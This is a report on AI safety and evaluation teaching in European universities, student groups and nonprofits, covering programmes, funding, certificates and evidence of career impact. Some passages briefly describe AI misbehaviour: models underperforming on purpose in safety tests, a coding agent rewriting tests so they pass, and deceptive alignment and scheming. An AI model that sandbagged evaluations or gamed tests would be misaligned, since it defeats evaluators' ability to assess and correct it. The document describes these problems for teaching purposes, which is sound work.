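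Linköping University lists *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a six-credit elective, in seven degree programmes for autumn 2027. Half of the credits are for labs and half for a group project. Students will both attack and defend models, with attacks such as poisoning the training data or inferring whose records it contained. The syllabus also covers attackers who use AI, and touches on fairness and regulation. Like much of the ETH course, it deals mainly with threats from outside the model.

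### The evaluation programme in Valencia

The International Programme on AI Evaluation ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, and ended with a week in Valencia. Its sponsor ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network for AI, announced 40 fully funded places and an expert diploma worth 15 ECTS credits. The programme had 150 scheduled hours: 90 online, 20 in practical courses and 40 in the final week. Fifteen credits normally take at least 375 hours, so most of the work was outside the timetable. The organisers' announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, listed the expected commitment as about 20 hours a week, roughly half a full-time student's load.

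José Hernández-Orallo is the programme's driving force, according to *European AI Law* (2026) from UPV, Valencia's technical university. He is a computer scientist who has worked on measuring machine intelligence for many years, and is a professor at UPV and a director of research at Cambridge. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supports Andriushchenko's research in Tübingen, funded the programme, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American nonprofit, helped with administration.

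The programme had ten modules, each with a small project. The early modules covered how AI systems work, how to design an experiment, and how to use benchmarks and leaderboards. Students then studied red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), tests of underlying abilities, interpretability, and evaluations of alignment and control. The last two modules covered governance and AI's effects on society. Workshops in Valencia covered specific dangers, such as AI systems helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

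Mason-Williams (2026), a doctoral student who took part, reports in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* that more than 600 people applied for the 40 places. For the final week he presented research, done with Microsoft, on how differences in models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. Other participants worked in teams on original evaluation studies. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), from a newsletter that Hernández-Orallo founded, put the group at that stage at "30+". Some of the 40 may have dropped out, or the newsletter's figure may be imprecise.

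ValgrAI calls this ten-module diploma the world's first academic programme dedicated to AI evaluation. The claim may well be right if "programme" excludes single courses, which exist elsewhere. Stanford AIMS Lab, for example, has written a textbook on AI measurement for a Stanford course, drawing on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities.

### Evaluation as a discipline

The organisers argue that evaluation needs its own training because people confuse its methods. Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of questions, while red-teaming shows that a certain failure is possible but not how often it happens. A manager who confuses the two might take a high benchmark score as proof that nobody can get around a model's safeguards.

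Such mistakes matter because static benchmarks still inform decisions about releasing, buying and regulating AI, a practice that *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts a tester chooses, so it is hard to show with confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

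Even an accurate average score can mislead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. That score is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

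Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Model A gets all of the easy questions right and none of the hard ones, while Model B gets 80% of each kind right. Both score 80%, so a buyer who sees only the averages has no reason to prefer either. But A is the better choice for a job with only easy questions, and it is useless for a job with only hard ones, where B succeeds 80% of the time.

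Capability-oriented evaluation tries to measure what a model can do in a way that carries over to new tasks. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that dividing the results by subject is not enough, because each subject's score still depends on how difficult its questions were. Zhou and colleagues instead rate every question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, and understanding what other people think. Zero means no demand of that kind, and five or more means very high demand. They had a language model apply the written rating rules to 16,108 questions and checked its ratings against people's.

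They then looked at how each model's success rate fell as the demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, and its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for that. Unlike an average, this comparison can both predict and explain the result, even for a task that nobody has tried on the model.

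The scales also separate real difficulty from the effects of test design. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will score only about 60% if each question contains ten additions and counts only when all ten are correct. These questions look much harder but require no more mathematical ability. Multiple-choice questions raise scores because a model can guess.

Microsoft helped develop this method, and its own account, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, someone who always predicts success is right 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' method also beat other automatic predictors, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is better evidence. Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below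 15% on another, which explains how researchers can disagree so sharply over whether models reason.

The main weakness of an ability profile for safety is that it assumes the model performs as well as it can. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes evidence that some models have begun to underperform on purpose in safety tests. A low score would then be falsely reassuring. The same newsletter describes work by some of its contributors on measuring what models tend to do as well as what they can do. The Valencia module on alignment and control deals with the problem more directly.

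Evaluation clearly has enough methods and characteristic mistakes to fill a course, but it is less clear whether it should be its own discipline. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), which Hernández-Orallo lists among his papers, maps traditions that differ in goals, methods and culture. Shared training could help people in one tradition learn what those in another already know. But Mason-Williams came away convinced that every evaluation needs context specific to its task. Statistics has the same problem and is still a discipline, though statisticians who work on drug trials have to learn some medicine.

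### Four days on mental health in Copenhagen

The A2S2 Seasonal School used one such context, mental health, as its main example. It ran from 20 to 23 January 2026 in Frederiksberg, a municipality surrounded by Copenhagen, and was worth 2.5 credits. The organisers, Sneha Das of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and Nicole Lønfeldt of the Danish capital region's health service, planned for 35 to 40 doctoral students, advanced master's students and early-career researchers. They wanted people from psychology and health as well as computer science, and did not require experience in mental health.

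The school had four themes. The first was human behaviour and judgement, and the second was how developers train a language model after its initial training and how alignment can fail at that stage. One case study was on ChatGPT as a psychotherapist. The third theme was robustness and security, and the fourth was evaluation in sensitive settings, including how to assess mental health and quality of life from text. Participants also worked on group projects.

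Mental health is a good test of what "alignment" should mean. The organisers include human wellbeing in their definition, whereas the usual one refers to what developers or users intend, and the two definitions can conflict. For example, a person with obsessive fears may ask a chatbot for reassurance twenty times a day. Each comforting answer does what the user asked but helps to keep the fear going. This is a form of the flattery problem from the Saarbrücken seminar that can harm a patient.

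Four days is very little time for all this. At 25 hours per credit, the school requires at least 62 hours of work, and even four ten-hour days would cover only 40, so students would have to do the rest before or after the school. The Turing Seminar in Paris carries the same credit but spreads its lectures over weeks, which gives students time to find out what they have misunderstood.

### Quick to start, hard to sustain

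A short programme can begin with a few organisers, a sponsor and a room. The Valencia team could try out ten modules without first persuading a faculty to change a degree. It could also invite teachers from Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, few of whom could have moved to Spain for a semester. The Copenhagen school had a DTU course number, which made it less independent but made the credit easier for DTU students to use.

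Students from elsewhere have to ask their own universities to recognise the credits, as do holders of ValgrAI's diploma, which is not a degree. This may not matter to participants who already work in the field.

Funding is a bigger problem. Fully funded places let ValgrAI choose applicants regardless of whether they could pay, but the programme could end if one foundation changed its priorities. By contrast, a professor who teaches an elective already has a salary. The Copenhagen school relied on support from the Danish Data Science Academy and also charged fees. Public money can pay for short programmes too. The Technical University of Sofia's *Blended Intensive Programme on Artificial Intelligence second edition (Cybersecurity)* charged no fee in autumn 2025. Students from its partner universities could travel to the final week on Erasmus+ grants, the EU's funding for study abroad. The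 programme awarded three credits, though for cybersecurity rather than alignment.

There are few places compared with the demand. Valencia turned away more than 560 applicants, and paying for all of them would have cost about fifteen times as much. The organisers opened some of the teaching to everyone through online seminars, including one by Tom Dietterich on estimating uncertainty, but viewers don't receive project feedback or a diploma.

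The announcement described the 2026 programme as a pilot that the organisers intended to turn into a full master's degree the following academic year. A master's would give students a recognised qualification and could bring in regular university funding, but it would need the formal approval that the pilot avoided. ValgrAI has invited people to join a next cohort, but it is unclear whether that will be another diploma group or the first year of the master's.

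## Courses run by student groups and nonprofits

Students at European universities can learn about AI safety without taking a course for credit. Student groups run reading courses in the evenings, often in university rooms, and nonprofits run residential bootcamps. These organisations also supply some of the teachers for accredited courses, write or pass on texts that both kinds of course use, and recruit students. In Paris, one nonprofit has done all of this.

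### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

EffiSciences, the nonprofit behind the first Turing Seminar, started in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards the century's most urgent problems. Its three topics were AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By June 2023, Dana and colleagues counted four employees and about twenty volunteers. They had also condensed the seminar into a one-day training session, with about 100 euros spent on food, and worked with other researchers to add an AI safety exam to those researchers' courses.

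EffiSciences set up CeSIA in 2024 to take over its AI work. CeSIA's budget for the first twelve months was $338,000, nearly two-thirds of it for salaries, and it had raised $150,000 when it appealed for the rest. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was its part-time scientific director. In a comment on the appeal, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether advocacy, research and teaching were too much for such a small organisation. Florent Berthet, the head of operations, replied that the activities supported one another, since technical work helped CeSIA make contacts in public institutions and teaching helped it find volunteers.

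When CeSIA announced its launch, it had eight employees and three freelancers. Its main funders were Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and an unnamed Swedish foundation. Segerie (2026) says in his CV that he leads seven people.

Most of CeSIA's work is now on policy. It contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and in September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with two partner organisations. The call asks governments to agree on limits that no AI developer may cross, and its signatories include 12 Nobel laureates. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, CeSIA's funding appeal from December 2025, lists the next steps as getting leading AI companies to agree on common risk thresholds and seeking a UN General Assembly resolution by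 September 2026. At the time of the appeal, Longview had just recommended a grant of $2 million over two years, which is about three times CeSIA's first-year budget each year, but none of the money had arrived. It is unclear whether it has since.

By May 2026 CeSIA was hiring again, for a head of policy analysis, a communications lead and an assistant to the leadership. In *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), it said its goal for the next 18 months was to build the capacity to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. In July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) published a white paper on research that anticipates the misuse of AI and on who funds that research, after a consultation it ran with CeSIA in ten countries.

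On his CV, Segerie divides the team's work into French, European and international policy, with no category for teaching. He still lists himself as head teacher of the Turing Seminar at both schools. He is also an evaluator for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028, working on the risk that models manipulate people.

### ML4Good's bootcamps

EffiSciences also created ML4Good, a residential bootcamp in technical AI safety, in 2022. In the early version, two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days together, usually in a rented lodge in the countryside. The trainees learned the basics of PyTorch, then built a transformer from scratch and studied some reinforcement learning and interpretability. This technical work took about seven hours a day at first, with talks and discussions of the alignment literature in the evening. Towards the end, the trainees read more and did small projects.

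A ten-day camp at seven hours a day takes 70 hours, about as much work as the 2.5-credit Turing Seminar. Dana and colleagues put the cost at roughly 900 euros per participant. Some of the camps have received public money through Erasmus+, even though they carry no credit.

ML4Good now has its own organisation. Its first governance bootcamp, in July 2025, still lasted ten days (ML4Good, *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, 2025). ML4Good (2026) announced four eight-day camps in Europe for late summer and autumn 2026, two technical and two on governance and strategy, with about 20 people in each. Teaching, food and accommodation were free, but participants generally paid for their own travel.

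The organisers wanted applicants who already had some experience of the subject, for example through a university course, an online course or events with a local student group. A student could therefore take the Turing Seminar in the autumn and apply to a bootcamp the next summer. People from the camps also go on to start university groups. Lausanne AI Alignment, for example, was a spin-off of the first French camp and soon helped to run a camp of its own.

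### Courses that many groups share

Even a short course involves a lot of administration for a few volunteers, and the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) does much of it for them through AI Safety Collab. The central team handles applications and timetables and trains discussion leaders, while local groups advertise the course and recruit the leaders. Participants meet weekly in groups of five to ten, mostly online.

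The largest cohort reported so far was in spring 2025. AIS Collab Germany, which ran two earlier rounds, reports that 372 people applied, 312 got in and 236 joined a group. London had the most participants, with 32, followed by Paris with 15 and Berlin with 12. The cohort was about four times the size of the previous summer's, but participants were spread so widely that few universities can have had more than a handful.

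Many people dropped out of the earlier German rounds, which were free and carried no credit. In winter 2023, 118 people applied, but 55 never came to a session. Attendance among the rest fell from about 90% in the first week to 40% in the eighth, and 30 people finished. In summer 2024, 38 of the 60 active participants finished, but only two handed in a project. The organisers estimated that they and the discussion leaders together spent nine or ten hours on each successful participant, even though participants did most of the learning by reading at home.

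AI Safety Collab shortened the course to an orientation week and four further weeks for winter 2026, using CeSIA's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. It reported a 54% completion rate for recent cohorts. According to *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, the programme had a grant from Lightspeed Grants but could not afford to pay discussion leaders that winter.

It then moved on to another subject with the *Better Futures Fellowship*, which ran from 31 August to 1 November 2026 and was about how to make the future go well if humanity survives. The course drew on work by the philosopher William MacAskill. It was further from AI safety than the earlier courses, although it included sessions on AI's character and on who might control very capable AI. Applicants needed relevant background. A nonprofit can change its programme this quickly because no degree depends on it, but local groups that relied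 on the introductory course may have to find a replacement.

### Four Thursdays at EPFL

Safe AI Lausanne started a fortnightly reading group at EPFL on 18 March 2026. A four-session course called the *AI Safety Fellowship* began there the next day, probably run by the same group. It met on Thursdays from 18:30 to 20:00, with a free dinner and a week off after Easter. Participants read for 40 minutes in each session, mainly from the *Atlas*, and then discussed the reading. There was no homework. The organisers assumed a basic knowledge of machine learning but none of AI safety.

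The first session was on why alignment differs from debugging. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a few lines of code and correct them. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the network further until the bad behaviour disappears from their tests, but it may still appear in situations they did not test.

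The second week covered specification gaming, where a system meets the stated target but misses its purpose. For instance, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. The same session covered the limits of human feedback, such as the flattery in the Turing Seminar's faulty-proof example.

The third session covered inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the goal it was rewarded for. The reading also covered "mesa-optimisers", trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. A network trained to win at chess might learn to plan ahead, which requires some internal measure of a good position. Training favours measures that lead to wins in the games the network has played, but those measures may be wrong in unfamiliar games. The session ended with deceptive alignment, in which a model's good behaviour in training is a pretence.

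The last session was on how people might supervise models more capable than they are. One approach is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested this by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor on language tasks, and with an improved training method it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. This was encouraging, but GPT-4's pretraining data included a great deal of human writing on those tasks, and there may not be as much for the problems future models will need supervision on.

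The order is sensible and much the same as in longer courses. But the programme took six hours in total, less than a quarter of the work for one ECTS credit, and only two hours and forty minutes of that was reading. A participant could learn what deceptive alignment means without examining the evidence for it.

Participants in Germany reported more than two hours of preparation a week, and many stopped coming. The Lausanne organisers set no homework, which is a reasonable answer to that problem because nobody could fall behind on the reading. They also asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three sessions. The event page records 16 attendees. This was probably the easiest introduction to alignment available to most interested EPFL students, since no course on the subject appears in the 2025–26 study plans.

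### Groups in five other cities

The Groningen group, AISIG, has offered a programme closer to a university course. AISIG's *Courses* describes the 2024–25 programme as having two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion each week, ending in a project. Technical and governance students had separate cohorts with some shared material. The programme used the Hendrycks textbook, as Freiburg's seminar does. AISIG had previously taught more than 40 students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, over two years.

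AI Safety Amsterdam offered similar technical and governance courses this spring, using a curriculum from BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that runs online courses. It also had a small research group in which master's students in AI worked on mechanistic interpretability, supervised by Leon Eshuijs, and it was looking for more supervisors. Such supervision could help students whose own department has nobody to supervise a thesis on the subject.

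Zurich AI Safety recommends that participants in its *Paper Reading Group* have some machine learning experience and have taken an introductory course, such as its own. At one meeting, attended by 23 people, co-author Alex Lloyd presented a paper from the safety lab Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

Students at Saarland University launched a newer group, AI Safety Saarland, with a talk by Jan Kirchner, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and planned a research programme and a fellowship for the same semester. In spring 2024, AI Safety Gothenburg offered alignment and governance courses that more than 20 groups around the world hosted. Its members had already tried out early chapters of the *Atlas*, before the book had a name.

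Groups differ mainly in whom they teach. Groningen and Gothenburg have concentrated on beginners, while Zurich's reading group would be difficult for a law student new to alignment. All of them can choose texts faster than a university can approve a syllabus. Because they depend on students, a group may lose its best discussion leader to graduation every summer.

### What a certificate is worth

AISIG gives participants a certificate at the end of its courses, but states that the courses are not affiliated with the University of Groningen. A student therefore cannot use the certificate in place of an elective unless an exam board makes an exception.

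The obstacle to awarding credit is that the certificate doesn't depend on an assessment that someone can fail. The workload would be sufficient, since an eight-week course at four to six hours a week would take 32 to 48 hours, or between one and two credits' worth of work, before the project. According to CeSIA's list of courses, groups that use the *Atlas* commonly require participants to attend 80% of the sessions, read the book, take part in discussions and submit a project or something equivalent. None of these requirements tests whether participants have understood the book, and each group can set its own requirements. The German course in winter 2023 received fewer than five projects, yet 30 people completed it successfully.

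Based on this, AIS Collab Germany rightly recommended compulsory exercises, a final quiz or exam, and stricter rules for certificates. But stricter rules would probably drive away some of the volunteers' already small audience, since these students have other exams to pass.

Such a certificate still has some value because it shows that a student kept attending a course that earned no credit. In Groningen, it also shows that they passed a selective application process, whereas AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024. ML4Good treats online and university courses as equally good first steps, so the missing credit matters little when a student applies to the next programme in the field. An employer outside the field will probably learn more from the student's project, if there was one.

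### Teaching inside or alongside the degree

In Paris, a nonprofit teaches a degree course and writes the textbook for it. In the German cities of Saarbrücken, Tübingen and Bonn, and at ETH Zurich, university teachers and researchers run the accredited courses, and any student groups work alongside them.

The French arrangement let students earn credit for the subject without a professor at either school first having to specialise in it. Dana and colleagues wrote that the course strengthened EffiSciences' credibility and relationship with the universities, but that it had not been an efficient way to get students involved, partly because students could find few relevant internships in France.

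This arrangement leaves the course dependent on the nonprofit's priorities. If CeSIA decided that Segerie's time was better spent at the UN, the schools might have nobody ready to replace him. German courses can also disappear when a researcher leaves, but teaching is a normal part of an academic career, whereas it takes a nonprofit's staff away from campaigning.

Student groups that work alongside professors can cover what the degree leaves out. The ETH course is strong on attacks from outside a model but lists no lecture on models with hidden goals. Lloyd presented a paper on that subject elsewhere in Zurich. Students in Saarbrücken who don't get one of the 12 places in the AI Safety seminar can still attend the student group's events. In Lausanne and Groningen, where no dedicated accredited course was found, the student groups have to provide the introduction themselves.

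### Should an advocacy organisation teach for credit?

CeSIA's early funding appeal named advocacy as one of its core activities, and by 2026 it called itself an independent think-tank in CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter. Someone could argue that a university should not let such an organisation teach for credit, on these grounds:

1. Its income comes from donors who already regard AI as a serious danger.
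2. It wants particular laws and agreements, and persuaded students are useful to that cause.
3. It had made up its mind about the risk before it designed the course.
4. By awarding credit, a university lends its authority to what the organisation teaches.

The claims about funding are largely right, and CeSIA names most of its main funders publicly. But similar donors also support academics. Coefficient Giving, credited in the *Atlas* under its old name, funds Maksym Andriushchenko's research in Tübingen and paid for the evaluation programme in Valencia. A ban based on shared funders would therefore exclude many university researchers too. Teachers at small nonprofits are still more exposed, because they may lose their jobs if a grant ends, while a professor usually would not. This makes it riskier for them to say publicly that the danger now looks smaller.

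CeSIA also has a stake in policy. It campaigns for binding limits on AI and has criticised the European Commission for loosening its rules. Its head of public affairs, Charles Martinet, contributed to the *Atlas*. Critics could also point to the remark about credibility, which suggests that the organisers valued the university's name partly for what it could do for them.

The usual reply is that practitioners teach many subjects, as barristers do in law and company directors do in business, and that students benefit from their experience. At ETH, a company that tests AI systems gave the guest talk on governance, although strict rules would presumably increase its sales. The reply is most convincing where students also hear from other people, as law students may from permanent staff and from barristers on both sides of a dispute. Students on the MVA, the Paris master's degree, can take courses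 on responsible machine learning and on AI regulation, but only the Turing Seminar is mainly about the risks of general-purpose AI.

CeSIA's settled view of the risk is the most serious concern, because it could influence what students feel free to write. At its launch, CeSIA described many developers and policymakers as "completely oblivious to AI's potentially catastrophic risks". A student who thinks those risks are exaggerated might hesitate to say so in a project that its director will mark. Segerie has tolerated disagreement in public, notably from the two students who defended interpretability against him, but they disputed which research would help, not whether there was a serious danger.

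Academics also have firm views. In a for-credit course, Lucile Sassatelli teaches first-year students that artificial general intelligence is a fantasy, and Université Côte d'Azur would be wrong to stop her. The Paris course is easier to scrutinise than most university courses, because a sceptical professor can read the textbook, watch recorded lectures and object to specific claims. This openness protects students only if someone checks the materials.

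Universities also control which courses they list and can drop one from the next year's catalogue. In practice they have less control over marks, because an exam board can confirm a grade without reading the student's project.

These concerns justify some conditions, though not a ban. A professor from outside the organisation should be responsible for the course, and a second person should mark a sample of the projects. The reading list should include serious critics, and students should know who pays their teacher. It is unclear how many of these safeguards the two Paris schools already have. The safeguards would matter more if the seminar were compulsory, but it is a 2.5-credit elective, about a twenty-fourth of a student's year, and anyone who dislikes its premise can choose something else.

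## Do accredited courses bring students into safety work?

People who set up AI safety courses as field-building argue that the courses reach able students, that some of these students change their plans because of what they learn, and that there are jobs and research places for them to move into. They also argue that students and professors take the subject more seriously when it earns university credit than when it is taught in an evening reading group. If any one of the first three conditions doesn't hold, the courses may not bring students into the field. For example, students who are persuaded but find no place in it will work on something else.

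Most of the evidence comes from Dana and colleagues' June 2023 review of EffiSciences' first year of AI safety work. It covers the Turing Seminar and several other activities that the same people ran in the same period, which allows some comparison. The reviewers had organised these activities and were raising money at the time.

### The students

The claim about able students is the easiest to defend, at least in Paris. The MVA is a selective degree, and Dana and colleagues expected many of its students to become leading AI researchers. Enrolment in the seminar also grew. The first three courses had 40 students in total, and in early 2025 Grey and colleagues reported about 100 a year across the two *écoles normales*. It is unclear whether that lasted, since the seminar may not have run in autumn 2025.

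An able student may still have no interest in changing fields. Dana and colleagues advise other organisers to expect most of their impact to come from very few people, whom they can often recognise in advance by their talent or motivation. This may be good advice, but it weakens the case for the course, because students whom an organiser can pick out before the first lecture might well have entered the field without it.

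### Counting full-time equivalents

EffiSciences compared its activities using a measure it called the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". For each activity, the organisers estimated how much time the people it had influenced would spend on AI safety in the coming months, and counted only the time they would not have spent otherwise. For one person, the calculation is

contribution = *a* − *b*

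where *a* is the share of a full-time job that the person gives to AI safety after the activity, and *b* is the share they would have given without it. A student who spends half their time on safety, but would have spent a tenth anyway, adds 0.4. The total for an activity is the sum over everyone it influenced.

By this measure, Dana and colleagues credited their two French bootcamps with 7.4 full-time equivalents. Over the whole year they counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents. Their list of activities included founding the AI safety unit itself, so the 43 seem to include some of its founders and volunteers. They also defined engagement broadly, counting people who were still studying the subject, writing blog posts or leading discussion groups, as well as interns and people in policy jobs.

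The main weakness of the measure is *b*, which nobody can observe. The 7.4 could have come from 16 people who each gave 60% of their time to safety and would otherwise have given about 14%. If they would otherwise have given 40%, the total would be 3.2 for the same work. Organisers are badly placed to estimate *b* because they mostly see what people do after meeting them. Even *a* was partly a forecast, and it covered only a few months.

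When jobs are scarce, crediting a course with everything a former student does exaggerates the gain to the field. If a laboratory has one internship and two good applicants, training a third does not create another internship. The course can add at most the difference between the person the laboratory hires and the one it would otherwise have hired.

The review still deserves some trust because the organisers reported their failures. Four self-study groups they set up, made up mostly of former bootcamp participants, soon stopped meeting. They thought the roughly €12,000 they spent on hackathons was too much, and they judged their own seminar unfavourably. Organisers who are looking for donors have little reason to invent bad news, so these admissions are more credible than the total of 23.

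### Why the bootcamps look better

The plain counts of participants are more useful than the full-time equivalents, because they involve less guesswork.

| Activity | Participants | What the organisers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Turing Seminar, three courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training | 13% |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
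| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |

Two seminar students were also due to teach the course the following year. If they were not among the five, the seminar's share rises to 18%. With only five students out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. The outcomes also differ, since looking for further training is a weaker sign than being highly involved, and staying in contact is weaker still.

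Bootcamp participants and seminar students were different kinds of people before they started, so the figures don't show that a bootcamp is more than three times as effective as a course. Someone who gives up ten days to study AI safety in a country lodge is probably considering it as a career, whereas a student who picks the seminar needs the 2.5 credits anyway and may only be curious.

Selection can produce a high rate of entry into safety work even if a programme has no effect. In 2025 Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar that a typical bootcamp had 130 to 150 applicants for about 20 places. The selectors cared more about applicants' plans and intentions than about their technical background. If 15 of 140 applicants would go into safety work anyway, and the selectors admit nine of them to a camp of 20, then 45% of participants will end up in the field even if the camp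 changes nobody's career. The first camps in 2022 and 2023 may have been less selective, but self-selection can have the same effect.

The bootcamps could still well have changed some participants' plans, since they involved ten days of living and working with people who take the problem seriously. Dana and colleagues thought that much of the value came from getting participants started by persuading them that they could do useful work within two years. A weekly lecture offers students less of this contact and encouragement.

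The 36 bootcamp places cost about €900 each, or roughly €32,000 in total. That is about €2,000 for each highly involved participant, compared with about €4,000 for the hackathons. EffiSciences gave no figure for the seminar, but it needed no lodge or cook, and the students were already in Paris. A course that interests one student in eight could therefore be good value, even if a camp interests nearly half.

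The organisers called the seminar an inefficient way to engage people, and the only reason they gave was the lack of AI safety internships in France, where many of the best students were looking for one. The shortage is a serious obstacle because French master's students often finish their degree with an internship of several months, which can lead to a doctorate or a first job. But it cannot explain the whole gap between the seminar and the French bootcamps, whose participants faced much the same shortage. The rest probably comes from who signed up, how intensive the bootcamps were, and a definition of involvement that did not require a job.

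### Evidence since 2023

Later figures are larger but no better as evidence. In its 2024 funding appeal, CeSIA wrote that the group had reached more than 1,000 students and directed more than 30 people towards safety careers. By 2026, Segerie reported that "hundreds" of professionals had moved into such careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. ML4Good had grown and was running 12 camps in 2025, so a large increase is possible. But Segerie does not give an exact number, define what counts as a move, or provide a separate figure for the seminar.

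ML4Good (2026) names the European Commission, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the research programme MATS among the employers of former bootcamp participants. This shows that some participants have found such jobs, but not how many or which programme should get the credit. Some people take a university course before a bootcamp, so the Turing Seminar and ML4Good could both count the same person as a success. Oliveira said that participants agree to fill in surveys after the camp, so ML4Good should have the data for a proper follow-up, but it is unclear whether it has published one.

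In surveys of participants in the German courses without credit, about a quarter of respondents planned some step towards a safety career, which could include writing a thesis on the subject. About half of respondents in winter 2023 and a quarter in summer 2024 said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. AIS Collab Germany warns that only 18 of 63 participants replied in the winter and 8 of 60 in the summer. A quarter of the summer respondents is two people, so the share of all summer participants planning a step towards a safety career could be anywhere from 3%, if none of those who didn't reply planned one, to 90%, if all of them did. The organisers recommended another survey three months after the course, which would at least identify people who had dropped their plans.

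The textbook's team mostly tracks readership and reader ratings. Grey and colleagues ask readers to rate each chapter, with averages of 3.7 out of 5 for older chapters and 4.2 for newer ones, and they aim for 4.5 on how well readers think they have understood. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* gives numbers of students, independent readers and academic sources, but no data on careers. These measures are sensible for a textbook but have little bearing on recruitment.

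Ordinary course evaluations would not show whether students enter safety work either, since students can rate a course highly and then work in another field. In the evaluation of Harvard's class on AI alignment and safety (Harvard, 2025), 44 of the 65 students responded. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. No comparable evaluation of a continental course has been found.

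Teaching people about AI seems easier than changing what they want to do. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compared pupils' answers before and after one-day workshops. On a scale where zero means no effect, the effect was 0.45 for self-reported knowledge of AI but only 0.19 for interest in an AI career. Master's students who take a whole course have far more time than these pupils to reconsider their careers, but they also start with firmer plans.

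### Places to go by 2026

EffiSciences saw the shortage early and tried to create places itself. By June 2023 it had one research intern and wanted to offer more internships and open a laboratory in Paris. CeSIA then set aside $50,000 of its first year's budget for research grants and internships combined. Supervisors were scarce too. In an undated appeal, EffiSciences looked for outside mentors to spend one or two hours a week, for about three months, with groups of up to three students. That it had to look outside for at most about 26 hours of an expert's time suggests that few experts were available locally.

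In February 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its mission is to bring together existing bodies, so it may not have created many jobs. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) invited applications from people in Paris or elsewhere in Europe and did not require French, but its posts were in policy, communications and administration and offered little to a mathematician looking for a research internship.

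Prospects seem better for doctoral students and postdocs outside France. Three research groups are behind the University of Tübingen course, and EPFL has a postdoctoral post in alignment. Jeanne Salle, whom Grey and colleagues describe as an AI safety teacher at ENS Ulm, is apparently now a doctoral student in one of the Tübingen groups. She is the clearest case of someone moving from the Paris course into research, though she was a teacher on it and had to go to Germany.

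The shortage has therefore probably eased for people who can move abroad and already have some research experience. There is no good evidence that it has eased for master's students who want an internship in France, and ML4Good's change of direction suggests it has not. Oliveira told Gaspar that professionals are easier to place than people with only an academic background, which was one reason to recruit more professionals. If that is right, a few more supervisors would do more for the field than another seminar.

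### Respectability

EffiSciences kept the seminar mainly for the credibility it brought. Dana and colleagues observed that AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so professors could easily teach it and get research support. They hoped AI safety would gain the same standing, so that students would not have to choose between it and an academic career.

The organisers have clearly benefited. In 2023 they cited their courses as a reason for the French media to consult them about AI risks, and Segerie mentions the course in the opening lines of his CV. Evidence that the courses have helped the field is harder to find. It would be convincing if a French professor with no ties to the nonprofit chose to teach AI safety or supervise theses on it. In Tübingen and Bonn, people who already worked on AI safety started the courses, so research seems to have made the teaching possible there.

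### Engineers who never join the field

A course could also be worthwhile even if it recruits nobody into safety work. Most MVA students will build AI systems, and an engineer who has learned how human feedback can train a chatbot to flatter users may design a better test for flattery. CeSIA says it wants a culture of AI safety in public institutions, universities and industry, which requires people outside safety work to know the subject. On this view, the 33 or more seminar students who did not seek further training or return to teach may matter more than the few who did.

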